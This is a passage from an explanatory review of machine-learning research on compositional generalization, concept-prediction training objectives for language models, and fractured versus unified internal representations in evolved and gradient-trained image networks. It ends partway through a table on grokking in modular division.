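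On the first division, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini all scored below 3%. These models are now old and hadn't practised on the roughly 83,000 training episodes, so the comparison shows the value of practice on this task more than any general advantage over language models. A specialised model with eight billion weights scored 78.20%, but only after further training on each test episode's study examples.

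The held-out sets of changes make this a stronger test of new combinations than Lake and Baroni's validation episodes, where most combinations of rule forms were familiar. Accuracy still depended on examples of the intermediate steps. Without the examples of single changes, average accuracy fell to 75%. Without the examples of two changes together, it fell to 21%, with large differences between the four divisions. Similarly, Ito and colleagues found that practice with single rules helped a network little until it also practised with pairs.

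The puzzles never require more than three changes, and Mondorf and colleagues didn't run tests like those of Willkomm and colleagues. The network can generalize from two changes to three, but nobody knows whether it could handle four, or a rule that depends on something other than shape, colour or a neighbour.

### Are people any different?

The failures count against the network as a model of human thinking only if people would do better. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how people would perform on their tests of unfamiliar rules and chains. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would have no trouble with a rule such as "four times", but they didn't test anyone.

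People may also owe their systematic abilities to practice. Lake and Baroni point out that children become better at learning words as they grow, and that mathematics and logic take years of schooling. They suggest only that incentives and practice could play a role similar to the network's training, not that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars. If so, people might be systematic only within the range of their experience, as the network is.

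Russin and colleagues predict from this view that people should combine familiar concepts more successfully than unfamiliar ones. But it is hard to show that a task is unlike anything a person has experienced. They also cite evidence that some related abilities, such as sensitivity to the hierarchical structure of sentences, don't depend on formal education. People could still learn these abilities from everyday language, which provides a lot of unplanned practice.

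Experiments comparing people with trained networks give mixed evidence on whether practice teaches general rules. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024), a network that had practised on related tasks reproduced both people's success with new combinations and the effect of the material's order on their learning. The paper treats the idea that people learn compositionality as a conjecture that is difficult to study. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), people's behaviour fitted simple compositional rules, while artificial agents with similar practice performed well by using statistical patterns, so similar scores can come from different strategies.

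Human mistakes don't settle the question either. Someone who knows the rules of a language can still misunderstand a sentence when tired or distracted, so Goodale and Mascarenhas distinguish what people know from how well they perform on a given occasion. A network could also have learned a rule and fail to apply it. But the version Goodale and Mascarenhas tested had trained only on correct answers, and Lake and Baroni had presented it as the more systematic one.

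Lake and Baroni's participants also learned this unusual task in about 23 minutes, without first practising on 100,000 similar grammars as the network had. If earlier experience taught them how to do this, that experience must have been broad enough to carry over to a new kind of problem. The network's practice didn't carry over even to a word meaning "once". Its success therefore gives little support to the idea that people learn to be systematic, though this difference doesn't disprove the idea.

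### Does practice make a network easier to interpret?

We can't answer this question from these experiments, because none compares the internal structure of a network that practised in this way with that of a normally trained network. Lake and Baroni's command task would allow such a comparison, because both kinds of training produced almost no errors on familiar commands but very different results on new commands with "jump". Researchers could examine both networks to see whether the one that generalises is also easier to understand.

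In the closest existing work, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) trained a single transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers on 10,000 episodes similar to Lake and Baroni's. The network answered 98% of new test episodes correctly. They then identified the attention heads responsible and worked out what each one did.

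Suppose A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and one study example shows that *A S D* gives pink, red. The function S therefore swaps its arguments. To answer the query *B S A*, the network does roughly the following:

1. One head marks A as the third item in the query and B as the first.
2. Another passes these marks on to the colours, so red gets "third" and blue gets "first".
3. Two more heads work out where each colour in the study example came from. Pink came from D, the third item in *A S D*.
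4. When the network produces its first circle, a further head looks up the first colour in the example's answer, pink, and retrieves "third".
5. The output head looks for the colour marked "third" in the query and finds red.

The network repeats the last two steps to produce blue.

Tang and colleagues tested this account by changing the network's activity. When they swapped the position information for A and B, the output head's attention moved from red to blue, as they had predicted. Switching off the heads that carry this information also removed it from later stages. These changes didn't fully control the network's final answers, because several heads have similar functions.

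A person can follow these steps and use them to predict the effect of a change, so this network is intelligible to a useful degree. But finding the circuit took a lot of manual work, and the circuit covers only a single use of a function, not a whole grammar. The researchers also didn't examine a network trained differently, so they can't say whether practice made the circuit easier to find.

The circuit suggests why practice might produce the pattern of successes and failures that Willkomm and colleagues observed. It takes the arrangement in a study example and fills it with new colours, which works for any familiar pattern. It doesn't represent "swap" as a rule that could also act on the result of another function. Lake and Baroni's network is larger and may work differently, but a network that relied on such substitution could answer *a f b g c* and *b c a f d* correctly and still be unable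 to combine them.

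## What happens when a language model is trained to predict concepts as well as words?

Practice tasks change the problems a network works on. Another way to influence its representations is to change what it has to predict. The theory in *I Predict Therefore I Am* suggests that next-token prediction alone may produce some conceptual structure, but this objective rewards only the exact token that comes next. Several research groups have therefore added a second target, which they call a concept, though they mean different things by it:

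- Zheng and Shani (2026), in *Conceptizer*, define a concept as a set of words that can replace one another in a sentence, such as *safety* and *protection*.
- Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, define it as a learned code for a block of four tokens. They call their model ConceptLM.
- Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, take their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They call their method CoCoMix.

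All three methods improved language models on at least some tests. It is harder to tell whether the concepts caused the improvements, because adding a new target can also change which words matter most in training, how much computation the model does and how its layers connect.

### Sharing credit between *safety* and *protection*

Suppose a training text contains "practice the following sun" and the next word is *safety*. In Zheng and Shani's example, a Llama model with about a billion weights gives *safety* and *protection* a probability of 32% each. Ordinary training raises the score of *safety* and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its probability. The score of *protection* therefore falls the most, although it fits the sentence just as well.

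An earlier method, which Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, describe, groups words such as *mom*, *mommy* and *mother* and rewards the model for predicting any of them. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, reward the total probability of the group. If the group contains only *safety* and *protection*, the loss is

$$-\log\big(p(\text{safety})+p(\text{protection})\big)$$

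This is small whenever the two words together are likely, whichever of them the model prefers.

Conceptizer replaces these separate groups with one fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts:

1. Two language models and WordNet, a database of word meanings, proposed synonyms for nouns, verbs and adjectives in educational web pages. A third language model kept the ones that fitted each sentence. For the example, it kept *protection*, *prevention* and *care*.
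2. Zheng and Shani merged overlapping groups of synonyms into concepts. Concept 1450 includes *safety*, *protection* and *security*.
3. They gave each word a share of the credit, based on how often the third model had accepted it as a replacement for *safety*. *Safety* gets 37%, *protection* 36%, *prevention* 23% and *care* 4%.
4. They turned these shares into a target for the concepts. All of the share for *safety* goes to concept 1450, which contains more of the sentence's synonyms than almost any other concept. The other words divide their shares among the concepts they belong to. Concept 1450 ends up with 68.7%.

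The model still outputs probabilities for words, so training has to convert them into probabilities for concepts. It divides each word's probability equally among the word's concepts. *Safety* belongs to nine, so its 32.1% contributes about 3.6 percentage points to concept 1450. *Protection* belongs to 22 and contributes about 1.5. Including other words, the concept starts at 5.2%, far below its target. In symbols,

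$$p(c)=\sum_{v\in c}\frac{p(v)}{n_v},\qquad L_{\text{concept}}=-\sum_c q(c)\log p(c)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of word $v$, $n_v$ is the number of concepts it belongs to, and $q(c)$ is the target for concept $c$. Training adds 0.6 times this loss to the ordinary next-token loss, plus a term that keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

The table compares how strongly each loss initially pushes the scores of the two words up or down:

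| Loss | *Safety* | *Protection* |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | +0.68 | −0.32 |
| Total probability of the two words | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Conceptizer's concept loss | +0.19 | +0.02 |

The concept loss removes the penalty on *protection* but rewards it much less than *safety*, because *protection* belongs to many other concepts. It also very slightly raises the scores of words that don't fit, such as *bunker* and *fortress*, because they belong to concept 1450 too.

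After training, the model gave *protection* a probability of 42.1%, compared with 38.6% after the same training without the concept loss. But *safety* fell from 34.0% to 25.5%, and the total for *safety* and its three synonyms fell from 75.8% to 71.4%. In a Qwen model the total rose from 67.4% to 75.7%, and in a Falcon model it fell from 76.6% to 47.4%. The example sentence came from the training text, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. Still, it shows that sharing credit can move probability between synonyms without making the shared meaning more likely.

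### Right synonyms, wrong synonyms and extra weight

Zheng and Shani trained nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with about one to eight billion weights each. On new text, at positions with a concept target, the typical probability of the synonyms was 2.2 to 3.1 times as high as after ordinary training. The actual next word also became more likely.

Over all tokens, however, ordinary training gave the lowest perplexity in every model. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives the actual next token, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 20. The smallest Llama model had a perplexity of 17.85 after ordinary training and 19.31 with Conceptizer. Ordinary training optimises perplexity directly, so somewhat higher perplexity with other training methods is unsurprising.

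To test whether the synonyms' meaning mattered, Zheng and Shani also trained control models in which each position got the synonyms of some other position, so *safety* might share credit with words for cooking. For each of the nine models, they compared Conceptizer with this control, ordinary training and the original model, making 27 comparisons. Conceptizer scored higher in 26 of the 27 on both a group of science-question tasks and a group of tasks about sentiment, emotion and toxicity. In each group, the original model scored higher in the remaining comparison. Conceptizer's gains over ordinary training were 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on science questions and 0.5 to 1.0 on sentiment. On commonsense tasks, no method was consistently better.

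The randomized control shows that the right synonyms work better than wrong ones, but not that they work better than none, because the wrong synonyms lowered the sentiment scores of all nine models below those from ordinary training.

Zheng and Shani tried a version with no synonyms on the smallest model of each family. It applies the extra loss to the word that actually came next and ignores all alternatives. This matters because fewer than one position in 400 has a concept target, and the extra loss gives each of them about 400 times the weight of an ordinary position in the Llama runs. The table shows accuracy on the science questions for one training run of each kind:

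| Extra training signal | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.01% | 64.01% | 62.26% |
| Randomized synonyms | 58.62% | 64.48% | 62.81% |
| More weight on the actual word | 59.45% | 64.76% | 64.39% |
| Conceptizer | 59.22% | 65.36% | 63.95% |

Putting more weight on the actual word worked better than Conceptizer in two of the three models. On the sentiment tasks, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. Much of the improvement could therefore come from concentrating on informative nouns, verbs and adjectives, without any sharing between synonyms. Including synonyms clearly makes other suitable words more probable. In the Llama model, the total probability of those words was typically 0.46% with Conceptizer and 0.30% with the extra weight alone. Conceptizer also increased perplexity over all tokens less than the extra weight did.

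Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that meaning matters. They averaged each model's final-layer vectors over a sentence and checked whether sentences that people judge to be similar have similar vectors. Models trained to predict groups of synonyms matched human judgments better than models that put more weight on nouns, verbs and adjectives, even when the two kinds had about the same perplexity over all tokens. The synonym-group models also did better than models trained in the ordinary way on extra copies of the text with synonyms substituted, so exposure to more synonyms doesn't explain the result.

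Conceptizer didn't reliably reproduce this benefit. On the same nine collections of sentence pairs, it beat ordinary training in only three of the nine models, though it beat randomized synonyms in all of them. The reason for the different results isn't clear, because the studies differ in their models, losses and amount of training. Across a wider set of 40 tasks that use a model's vectors, ordinary training had the best average in five models and Conceptizer in three.

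### Codes for blocks of four tokens

ConceptLM derives its concepts from blocks of four tokens rather than from a list of synonyms. It averages the vectors within each block, then represents the average with entries from learned codebooks, a step called vector quantization.

Suppose the average is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8). The model cuts it into two segments, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8), and has a codebook for each. If both codebooks contain only (1,0) and (0,1), the nearest entries are (1,0) for the first segment and (0,1) for the second, so the quantized vector is (1,0,0,1). In the real model, each codebook has 64 entries, and the number of segments depends on the size of the model.

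Two additional layers take the averages of earlier blocks and predict the next one. For each segment, they assign weights to the codebook entries and add the weighted entries together. The model then adds the predicted vector to the token vectors it uses to predict the words of the next block. Training combines three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{token}} + L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{codebook}}$$

The first is the ordinary next-token loss. The last moves codebook entries closer to the averages they stand for. The concept loss measures the distance between the predicted vector $\hat c_t$ and the block's actual average $c_t$, averaged over all predicted blocks:

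$$L_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=1}^{M-1}\lVert \hat c_t - c_t\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the number of blocks. The target is the average before quantization, so the model can mix any number of entries to get close to the target vector and doesn't have to pick a single code.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch. ConceptLM matched the performance of the largest standard version with 76% of the training tokens or 63% of the weights. Because ConceptLM has extra layers, they also trained a baseline with two more ordinary layers to match ConceptLM's size.

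A more revealing comparison is with ContextLM, introduced in *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It also predicts a vector for each block of four tokens and uses it to predict the words, but it has no codebook or concept loss. The next-token loss alone trains the whole model. Each predicted vector affects several tokens, so it is more useful when it contains information that helps predict all of them.

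The table shows average perplexity on four collections of text, as Liu and colleagues report it:

| Size of GPT-2 (weights) | Standard | Two more layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 101.94 | 99.14 | 87.19 | 84.75 |
| 355 million | 52.57 | 52.55 | 43.06 | 40.51 |
| 774 million | 36.35 | 32.89 | 31.80 | 29.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.68 | 30.01 | 25.93 | 26.38 |

ConceptLM beats the model with two more ordinary layers at every size, so extra weights don't explain the improvement. But ContextLM gets most of the same improvement without an explicit concept target, and at the largest size its average perplexity is lower. This is because of a single test where perplexity is high enough to dominate the average, and ConceptLM is slightly ahead on the other three. Still, Dai and colleagues report that ContextLM matched the standard model with 77% of the tokens or 61%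 of the weights, which is almost the same savings as ConceptLM's.

### Is a harder target enough?

Liu and colleagues attribute ConceptLM's success to a harder training task. They tested the contribution of each loss by training small models of about 160 million weights on 30 billion tokens:

| Model and losses | Accuracy on nine tasks | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with two more layers | 40.1% | 71.4 |
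| Ordinary model that predicts four tokens at once | 38.4% | 81.2 |
| ConceptLM with only the next-token loss | 39.6% | 69.3 |
| ConceptLM without the codebook loss | 39.5% | 76.3 |
| ConceptLM with all three losses | 40.3% | 68.1 |

The paper prints 59.8 as the average perplexity in the first row, but the four scores it lists average 71.4.

Removing both concept-related losses lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points and raises perplexity by only 1.2. The concept loss helps only when combined with the codebook loss, and alone it makes perplexity worse. Predicting four tokens at once is also a harder task, but the model trained to do it did worst, so difficulty alone didn't help in these models. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier research found no benefit from multi-token prediction in models with fewer than three billion weights, so it might do better at a larger scale.

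A simpler explanation is that the design of the network accounts for most of the improvement. Both ContextLM and ConceptLM have layers that process whole blocks and pass a prediction about the next block to the token layers. This may make it easier to use information from earlier in the text. The advantage over ordinary models grew when Liu and colleagues trained on longer passages. Dai and colleagues found the same for ContextLM, which again suggests that the explicit concept target isn't necessary.

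The effect was much smaller in a larger model that had already learned to predict text. Liu and colleagues added the concept layers to the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6 on four tests, 0.4 points more than a version with two extra ordinary layers. But the original design scored 47.5 with the same additional training, so most of the 0.4-point difference arose because the extra ordinary layers made the model slightly worse.

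### Learning from the features of a smaller model

CoCoMix takes its targets from a 124-million-weight GPT-2 already trained on similar text. A sparse autoencoder converts the activity of GPT-2's middle layer into 32,768 features, with at most 32 active for each token. It is trained to reconstruct the original activity from the active features. Because so few features can be active at once, each often stands for something a person can recognise, such as website addresses.

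For each token in the training text, the method works as follows:

1. It estimates how much each feature affects the probability that GPT-2 gives to the actual next token, and selects the four with the most influence.
2. The new model learns to predict these four features from its own activity.
3. It compresses the features it predicts into a single vector and inserts this after the token's own vector.
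4. The remaining layers use both vectors to predict the next token.

With $\mathcal I$ as the set of four selected features and $z_t$ as the model's scores for all features, the total loss for a token is

$$L = L_{\text{token}} + 0.1\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\mathrm{CE}(z_t,i)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss for predicting feature $i$.

A model with 1.38 billion weights, trained to predict concepts as well as words, needed 21.5% fewer training tokens than an ordinary model to reach the same perplexity, a saving of about 43 billion tokens. But the inserted vectors double the number of vectors that the later layers have to process, so each token requires more computation. The saving also leaves out the computation used to train GPT-2 and the autoencoder, so the method doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation.

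Tack and colleagues tested several other explanations for CoCoMix's gains. They compared it with distillation, which also transfers knowledge from GPT-2, by training the new model to match GPT-2's word probabilities. After training on 20 billion tokens, the largest model averaged 48.7% on five reasoning tasks with ordinary training, 49.1% with distillation and 49.7% with CoCoMix. In smaller models with 69 million weights, CoCoMix did better than inserting learned vectors that carried no concept predictions but required a similar amount of computation. The extra computation therefore doesn't explain the whole gain. CoCoMix also did better than models that predicted GPT-2's full activity vector instead of selected features.

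These controls suggest that the choice of target matters, but they don't show that the target's meaning matters. Selecting the most active features instead of the most influential ones made training noticeably less efficient. The best features are therefore the ones most informative about the next token, and a feature could be informative whether or not it matches a human concept. Tack and colleagues didn't report a control equivalent to the randomized synonyms, such as training with features selected for unrelated text.

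None of the three methods has been tested for compositional generalization with tests like those for colours and shapes. Their evaluations measure perplexity and performance on question answering and other standard tasks. They don't control which combinations of concepts appeared in the training data, so they can't show whether predicting concepts helps a model reuse them in new combinations.

### What a person can read or change

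A concept in Conceptizer is a list of words, so a person can read it. But a list can contain up to 169 words, and the training target can be the wrong concept. In a passage about a light water reactor, where *light* describes the type of water, the Falcon target was a concept about illumination. A more basic limitation is that the concepts exist only in the training loss. The model's design doesn't change, and it still outputs words. Its word probabilities can be converted into concept probabilities, but so can those of a model trained without the concept loss.

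Zheng and Shani didn't test whether the model's internal activity had become easier to interpret. Their sentiment tasks come closest, because in them a linear classifier identifies sentiment from the model's final-layer activity. The higher scores mean that sentiment became slightly easier to decode. The scores don't show that *safety* and *protection* share a representation, or that changing such a representation would affect both words.

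ConceptLM's codes are unlabelled, and Liu and colleagues don't report what any codebook entry stands for or how changing one affects the text. They do report that the model used nearly all the entries, which rules out a common failure in which a model uses only a few. The model also has little need to find concepts that recur, because there are more possible codes than possible blocks of text. Twelve codebooks of 64 entries allow $64^{12}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, codes, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6\times10^{18}$ blocks of four, so every possible block could have its own code.

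CoCoMix provides the most direct evidence that people can interpret the predicted features, because Tack and colleagues changed those features and observed the output. When they strengthened a feature related to website addresses, a model's completion of a sentence about the best platform for buying tickets included Ticketmaster.com. When they strengthened a feature related to dollars, the completion included a price of $25. So at least some predicted features affect the output in a way that a person can anticipate.

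Tack and colleagues give only a handful of examples, though, and don't report a success rate. Some of the examples are unconvincing. With a different prompt, strengthening a feature related to phones produced a sentence about a relational database. A feature labelled "aggressive tone" produced "I'm not sure what is going on here." Tack and colleagues describe these tests as successful, but a reader probably wouldn't guess from either output which feature they had changed.

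Even reliable steering would give only partial control. A concept bottleneck makes a model's answer depend on named concepts, but CoCoMix passes the ordinary token vectors to later layers alongside the predicted features. A person who reads the features therefore can't be sure that they include everything that influenced the model's next word.

The examples also don't show that concept training made the model easier to steer. Tack and colleagues changed the same features in the original GPT-2, using the sparse autoencoder fitted to its activity. When they strengthened the phone feature, GPT-2 wrote about Android, while the CoCoMix model wrote about databases. A fair test would fit a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary model of the same size as the CoCoMix model and compare how often people could predict the effect of changing a feature in each model.

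## Can a network perform well while its insides are disorganised?

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input but compute it in very different ways. One may store a concept once and reuse it while the other stores several unrelated copies, and no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one with organised insides and one with disorganised insides. They argue that ordinary training tends to produce the disorganised kind, and that this may be holding back even the largest models. The two networks clearly differ, but each draws only one picture, so it is much less certain that the argument applies to language models.

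### Networks that draw one picture

These networks take a pixel's horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance from the centre, and output the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running a network on every pixel draws a picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour.

Each hidden unit also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can display its activity as a picture and follow how the network builds the final image, unit by unit. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

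The units use a mixture of functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve of $x$ has the same value at −0.4 and 0.4, so any later unit that depends only on this value and on $y$ produces a symmetric pattern.

The skull comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites. The program then made random changes to the networks that generated the favourites to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue. The breeding algorithm, NEAT, started with very small networks and occasionally added units and connections. Visitors had no common target, so someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start selecting for teapots instead.

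Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The rearrangement was necessary because training got stuck in all three attempts with the original wiring. After 100,000 steps, the new network's picture was practically identical to the original.

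### One skull, two constructions

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the two sides match only in the final picture. The 12 layers before it contain an irregular patchwork, much of which looks nothing like a skull.

Two networks can draw the same simplified face, with eyes at $x=-0.4$ and $x=0.4$, in different ways. One first computes $|x|$, the distance from the middle, and draws an eye wherever this is close to 0.4. The other has a separate unit for each eye. Changing 0.4 to 0.5 in the first network moves both eyes outwards. In the second, the same change to one unit moves only one eye, so widening the face requires changing each unit separately.

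Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on the real networks by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the skull and broke its symmetry.

The researchers found the same contrast in networks that produce images of a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the gradient-trained version, changing the weights that controlled the apple's size also altered its stem. The researchers judged these changes by eye. They chose examples that showed each network at its best but were still typical, and published the full set.

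### Could the disorder be an illusion?

Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the gradient-trained skull network was organised after all, with its concepts along directions that don't match single units. First, they redrew its activity along its main directions of variation, which made it look only slightly more organised. Second, they changed groups of weights in random directions, which should affect both networks similarly if the gradient-trained network were just a rotated copy of the evolved one. The evolved network's picture still changed in recognisable ways, but the gradient-trained network's picture became distorted. Networks with standard units were also disorganised, so the unusual mixture of functions doesn't explain the disorganisation.

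However, the test of changing weights gives the evolved networks an advantage. Picbreeder produced new pictures by randomly changing weights, and visitors could continue only from pictures they found interesting. They would probably have abandoned a network if all its variations looked like noise. This process therefore indirectly rewarded meaningful responses to weight changes, whereas gradient descent rewarded only the right colours. The comparison shows that an organised solution exists and that this training didn't find it, but not how often training would miss such a solution on other tasks.

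### The hypothesis and its predicted costs

Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised form a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits one concept into disconnected copies, like the two separately drawn eyes. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other, like the apple's size and its stem. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, where each concept appears once and can change without disturbing the others. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically with gradient descent, tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

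They expect three kinds of harm:

- **Generalization:** a network may apply a rule only in the contexts where it learned that rule, so it should do worst where training data is sparse.
- **Creativity:** a network that doesn't represent the symmetry of faces will have trouble inventing a new face, even if it can draw one perfectly.
- **Continual learning:** if a network has separate procedures for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, a better method learned for one won't help with the other.

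The picture networks support these predictions only indirectly. Changing a network's weights shows which pictures are close to the skull, and learning should be easier if those pictures are sensible. But Kumar and colleagues didn't train the two skull networks on a second picture and compare how quickly each learned it or how much each forgot. They also couldn't test new combinations, because training had already covered every pixel.

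### From skulls to language models

The evidence from large models is mainly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts. When asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time instead of 9. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

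A fractured representation would explain these failures, but so might a preference for natural sentences. Replacing every other word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a model with that preference might fail even if it has a general rule for finding positions. GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it may have acquired a unified rule for adding, or may still have fractured rules that now cover more cases. If errors count as signs of fracture, but a model with fractured rules can also answer correctly, behaviour alone can't show whether a model's representation is fractured.

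Studies of models' internals give mixed evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb, and that a network trained on Othello games uses rules tied to particular squares. However, Zhang and McCoy found a shared structure of words and roles in language models.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are UFOs Real?* that the amount of training data may explain the difference. Models may represent well-covered topics in a unified way and rare ones in a fractured way. The experiments on grids of colours and shapes fit this idea, because networks trained on more combinations developed more additive representations. They also suggest that the skull is an extreme case, since a network that draws only one picture has no second skull for which to reuse its parts. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen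 if a network had to draw two, eight or trillions of skulls, but they do not run the experiment.

### Does the route matter?

Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning may matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before anything looked like a skull, and everything later was built on it. Gradient descent optimised directly for the skull, with nothing to make it establish symmetry first. Similarly, a language model learns from calculus and arithmetic texts at the same time, so it may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method.

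In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran the evolutionary algorithm NEAT with existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks were much larger than the networks that had originally produced the pictures. This suggests that a fixed target, and not just gradient descent, encourages disorder, although size is only a rough sign of it.

If open-ended breeding is what matters, repeating it without people would help researchers study why. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the visitors. The models chose parents for 20 generations at a time, then published a picture that other models could build on.

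The researchers judged the results less varied and evocative than the human archive. People also seemed to take bigger steps from one picture to the next. One human line of pictures went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while a similar car bred by the models came from a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. On a measure of visual variety, the standard version scored 0.614 and a random baseline scored 0.612. Giving the models a thousand different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but also produced more noisy and nondescript pictures.

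Earle and colleagues tried to recreate the conditions of Picbreeder, but not the quality of its networks' representations, so their results can't show whether breeding by AI models leads to organised networks.

### Fewer connections and the right depth

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, looked for the cause in the network's shape. They kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and trained new weights with gradient descent. Some of the evolved network's symmetric patterns returned, but only with suitable training settings.

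They then tried to find good wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. Their method starts with a fully connected network, finds pairs of units in the same layer that produce nearly the same picture, removes one unit from each pair and retrains the rest. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units had clearer and more symmetric patterns.

To measure organisation, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass:

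$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{weights whose change leaves the object recognisable}}{\text{all non-zero weights}}$$

With the least effective training algorithm they tried, their method scored 0.05 to 0.07 on the skull, butterfly and apple. Better algorithms more than tripled these scores. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero on all three pictures, so the scores don't depend only on how many weights remain.

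But the score is a rough measure. A weight that does nothing passes the test, because changing it doesn't affect the picture. A score of zero could also mean that a pruned network no longer draws a recognisable object, even before the test changes any weights.

The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell when the researchers added or removed a few. More complex pictures, as measured by how poorly they compress, tended to need more layers. But the researchers allowed their predictions an error of six layers in either direction, which is a lot when the score can drop within three. Anyone using the method would still have to train networks of many depths to find the best one.

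### Rewarding regular activity

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis, changed the objective instead. They train the main network together with an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructs the activity from them. The new objective penalises the main network when the reconstruction is poor. They call the second network a unified factored organizer.

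For the butterfly, one version takes the picture drawn by each hidden unit and compresses it to just two numbers. A regular picture that resembles those of other units is relatively easy to reconstruct, but an arbitrary pattern of speckles isn't. The main network's loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat r_k-r_k\rVert^2$$

Here $r_k$ lists the activity of unit $k$ on $n$ inputs, $\hat r_k$ is the organizer's reconstruction and $K$ is the number of units. The weight $\lambda(t)$ starts at zero, so the main network can begin learning its task before the penalty applies. The researchers first rescale each unit's activity to a standard size, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by weakening all its activity.

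The penalty could also fail if the organizer learned to reconstruct everything, because it would then adapt to the speckles and the penalty would no longer push the main network to remove them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore train the organizer only on the parts of the activity it already reconstructs best. In this version for the butterfly, it trains on a quarter of the pixels for each unit, while the main network's penalty still counts errors on all of them.

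The best resulting networks had more symmetric units than an ordinary gradient-trained network, though they drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Results varied with the random starting weights, and some networks with poor settings failed to draw the butterfly properly.

It is also unclear how closely these networks match the unified ideal. In the version that compresses each unit's picture, many units produced nearly identical pictures. Duplicates are easy to compress, but unnecessary copies are part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by fracture. Sheppard and colleagues judged the networks by looking at their units. They didn't report the effects of changing single weights, which was the most revealing test of the skull.

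### Generalising sooner

Their second experiment measured performance on new combinations. The task was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest, which paired familiar numbers in new ways.

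Networks often learn such tasks in two stages. In one run without the organizer, the transformer solved at least 99% of its training problems within 1,000 steps, but for tens of thousands of steps it solved almost none of the problems it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on these then climbed, reaching 99% after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

During the long wait before its accuracy on new problems rises, the transformer performs almost perfectly on familiar problems without having a general method, but its internal patterns gradually become more regular. Grokking shows that gradient descent can eventually replace a disorganised solution with an organised one. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, speeds up this change.

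Sheppard and colleagues tested whether the organizer could speed it up further. They applied the organizer either to the activity of hidden units or to the attention weights that the transformer uses when it produces the answer. The organizer compressed either one unit or attention weight across all problems, or a whole layer for one problem at a time. The table gives the median number of steps, over eight runs, needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. All runs used weight decay, which on its own gave a median of 98,000 steps.

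| What the organizer compresses | Trained selectively | Trained on everything | Random and never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
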